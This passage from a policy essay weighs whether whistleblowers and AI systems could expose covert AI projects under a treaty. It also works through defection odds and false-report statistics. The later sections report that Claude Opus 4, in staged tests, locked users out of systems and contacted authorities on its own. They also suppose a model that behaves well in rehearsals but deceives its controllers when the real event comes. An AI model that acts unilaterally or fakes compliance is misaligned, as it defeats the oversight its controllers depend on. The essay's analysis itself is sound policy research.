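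The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a competent Chinese effort. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. Alexander bases this estimate on the project's limited computing power, not on the number of staff. But the length of time matters a great deal for the risk that insiders defect, because the earlier example assumed that an AI program had to keep its secret for only two years.

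Over ten years, the 270 informed staff in the middle estimate would accumulate 2,700 person-years. Excluding former staff, the chance of exposure would be 24 percent at a defection rate of 1 in 10,000 per year and 93 percent at 1 in 1,000. A treaty that keeps covert projects short of chips makes insiders more useful because those projects have to stay secret for longer. The treaty would also have to last that long, and Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

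But a project doesn't need a decisive advantage to break a treaty. Even under the strictest limit, a project could commit a violation with 1,000 chips in about a month. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They count on whistleblowers to help find clusters this small, but one person could own and run 17 chips without telling anybody.

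### Silence and false reports

A treaty inspectorate has to reassure its members that nobody is cheating, and most of the time it would have no whistleblower reports. The lack of reports is reassuring only if somebody would probably have reported a real program. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a covert program and then receives no reports for two years. The table shows how likely the inspector should then think the program is, ignoring false reports and all other evidence. The defection rate here includes only disclosures that the inspector receives and believes.

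| Informed staff | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (low estimate) | 9.9% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| 270 (middle estimate) | 9.5% | 6.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,060 (high estimate) | 8.2% | 1.3% | Nearly 0% |

A lack of insider reports is very weak evidence that no small secret program exists, unless the staff of such a program would be very willing to talk. For a medium-sized program, raising the share of staff who would report it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would make a lack of reports strong evidence rather than weak evidence. Rewards, asylum and regular contact might achieve part of that increase, but nobody has tested whether they could raise the rate tenfold among vetted staff in a closed state.

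A closed state could also keep the rate low by cutting its engineers off from outsiders. Asylum is of little use to an engineer if neither he nor his family can get permission to travel. An anonymous website does not help if security officers have taken his phone and monitor every computer he uses. Similar restrictions may be why Biopreparat kept its secret for so long.

The three personnel-based methods also depend on many of the same people. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent, so that one can succeed where another fails. A chip's security features and a whistleblower probably are independent, but a state that chooses loyal staff, keeps them at home and trains them to lie would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and recruitment by foreign intelligence at the same time. Intercepted messages and stolen files would still offer some independent evidence.

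False reports make true ones less useful. Suppose again that the inspector initially sees a 10 percent chance that a program exists, and that a program with 270 informed staff would have a 42 percent chance of producing a genuine report within two years. If an innocent state has a 5 percent chance of attracting a false report in that time, a report raises the inspector's estimate to about 48 percent. If the chance of a false report is 20 percent, the estimate rises only to about 19 percent.

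A guilty government could also use false whistleblowers to waste inspections on empty buildings. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so false reports could use up the quota. Innocent governments would object that a rival could invent reports to get its inspectors into their sensitive sites. Inspectors could reduce both problems by asking whistleblowers for an address and checking it from outside before requesting a visit.

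### Could AI systems report violations?

Automation would leave fewer people to report a covert program, but the AI systems doing the work might report it themselves. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted on its own when testers staged serious wrongdoing, gave it suitable tools and told it to act boldly. It locked users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it emailed American regulators about faked clinical trial results.

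How often language models blow the whistle depends heavily on the circumstances. Agrawal and colleagues tested several models in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) and found that rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or they had a detailed procedure to follow. A covert program would presumably give its AI systems complex tasks and detailed procedures, and would not instruct them to act morally.

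At least one developer now discourages its AI from reporting misconduct to outsiders. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that an AI system could in principle be right to report severe misconduct this way. But the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough, and it wants Claude to more or less rule out unauthorized reporting for now. A treaty could require developers to authorize their models to report violations and train them to do so.

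A state with its own copy of a model could try to undo that training. It could also rehearse the violation, which it can't do with human staff. It could stage a prohibited training run 1,000 times, see how often the model tried to tell someone, and retrain it until the attempts stopped. It could then run the model in a building with no outside connection, or tell it that the government had declared the run. Thousands of copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they would not be independent witnesses.

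AI systems may be more useful as inspectors' assistants in organizations that have declared their work. Scher proposes that AI systems review these organizations' code and report only signs of prohibited research, which would protect trade secrets. He also observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors would need to be sure that the reviews took place, that nobody had tricked the reviewing system, and that the system was competent and was not sabotaging the process.

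Even a competent reviewer could produce too many false alarms. If it examined 10,000 code changes a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have to investigate ten false alarms a day. Such reviews would also miss a secret data center, which would not submit its code. Scher expects human whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

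A covert program could rehearse a violation to test whether its AI systems would report it, but it could never be quite certain of the result. Scher notes that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A model might therefore obey in every rehearsal and still report the real violation, and this possibility could deter some governments. However, a treaty could not safely rely on it, because the model would have to deceive the people who control it, and AI safety researchers are trying to prevent such deception.
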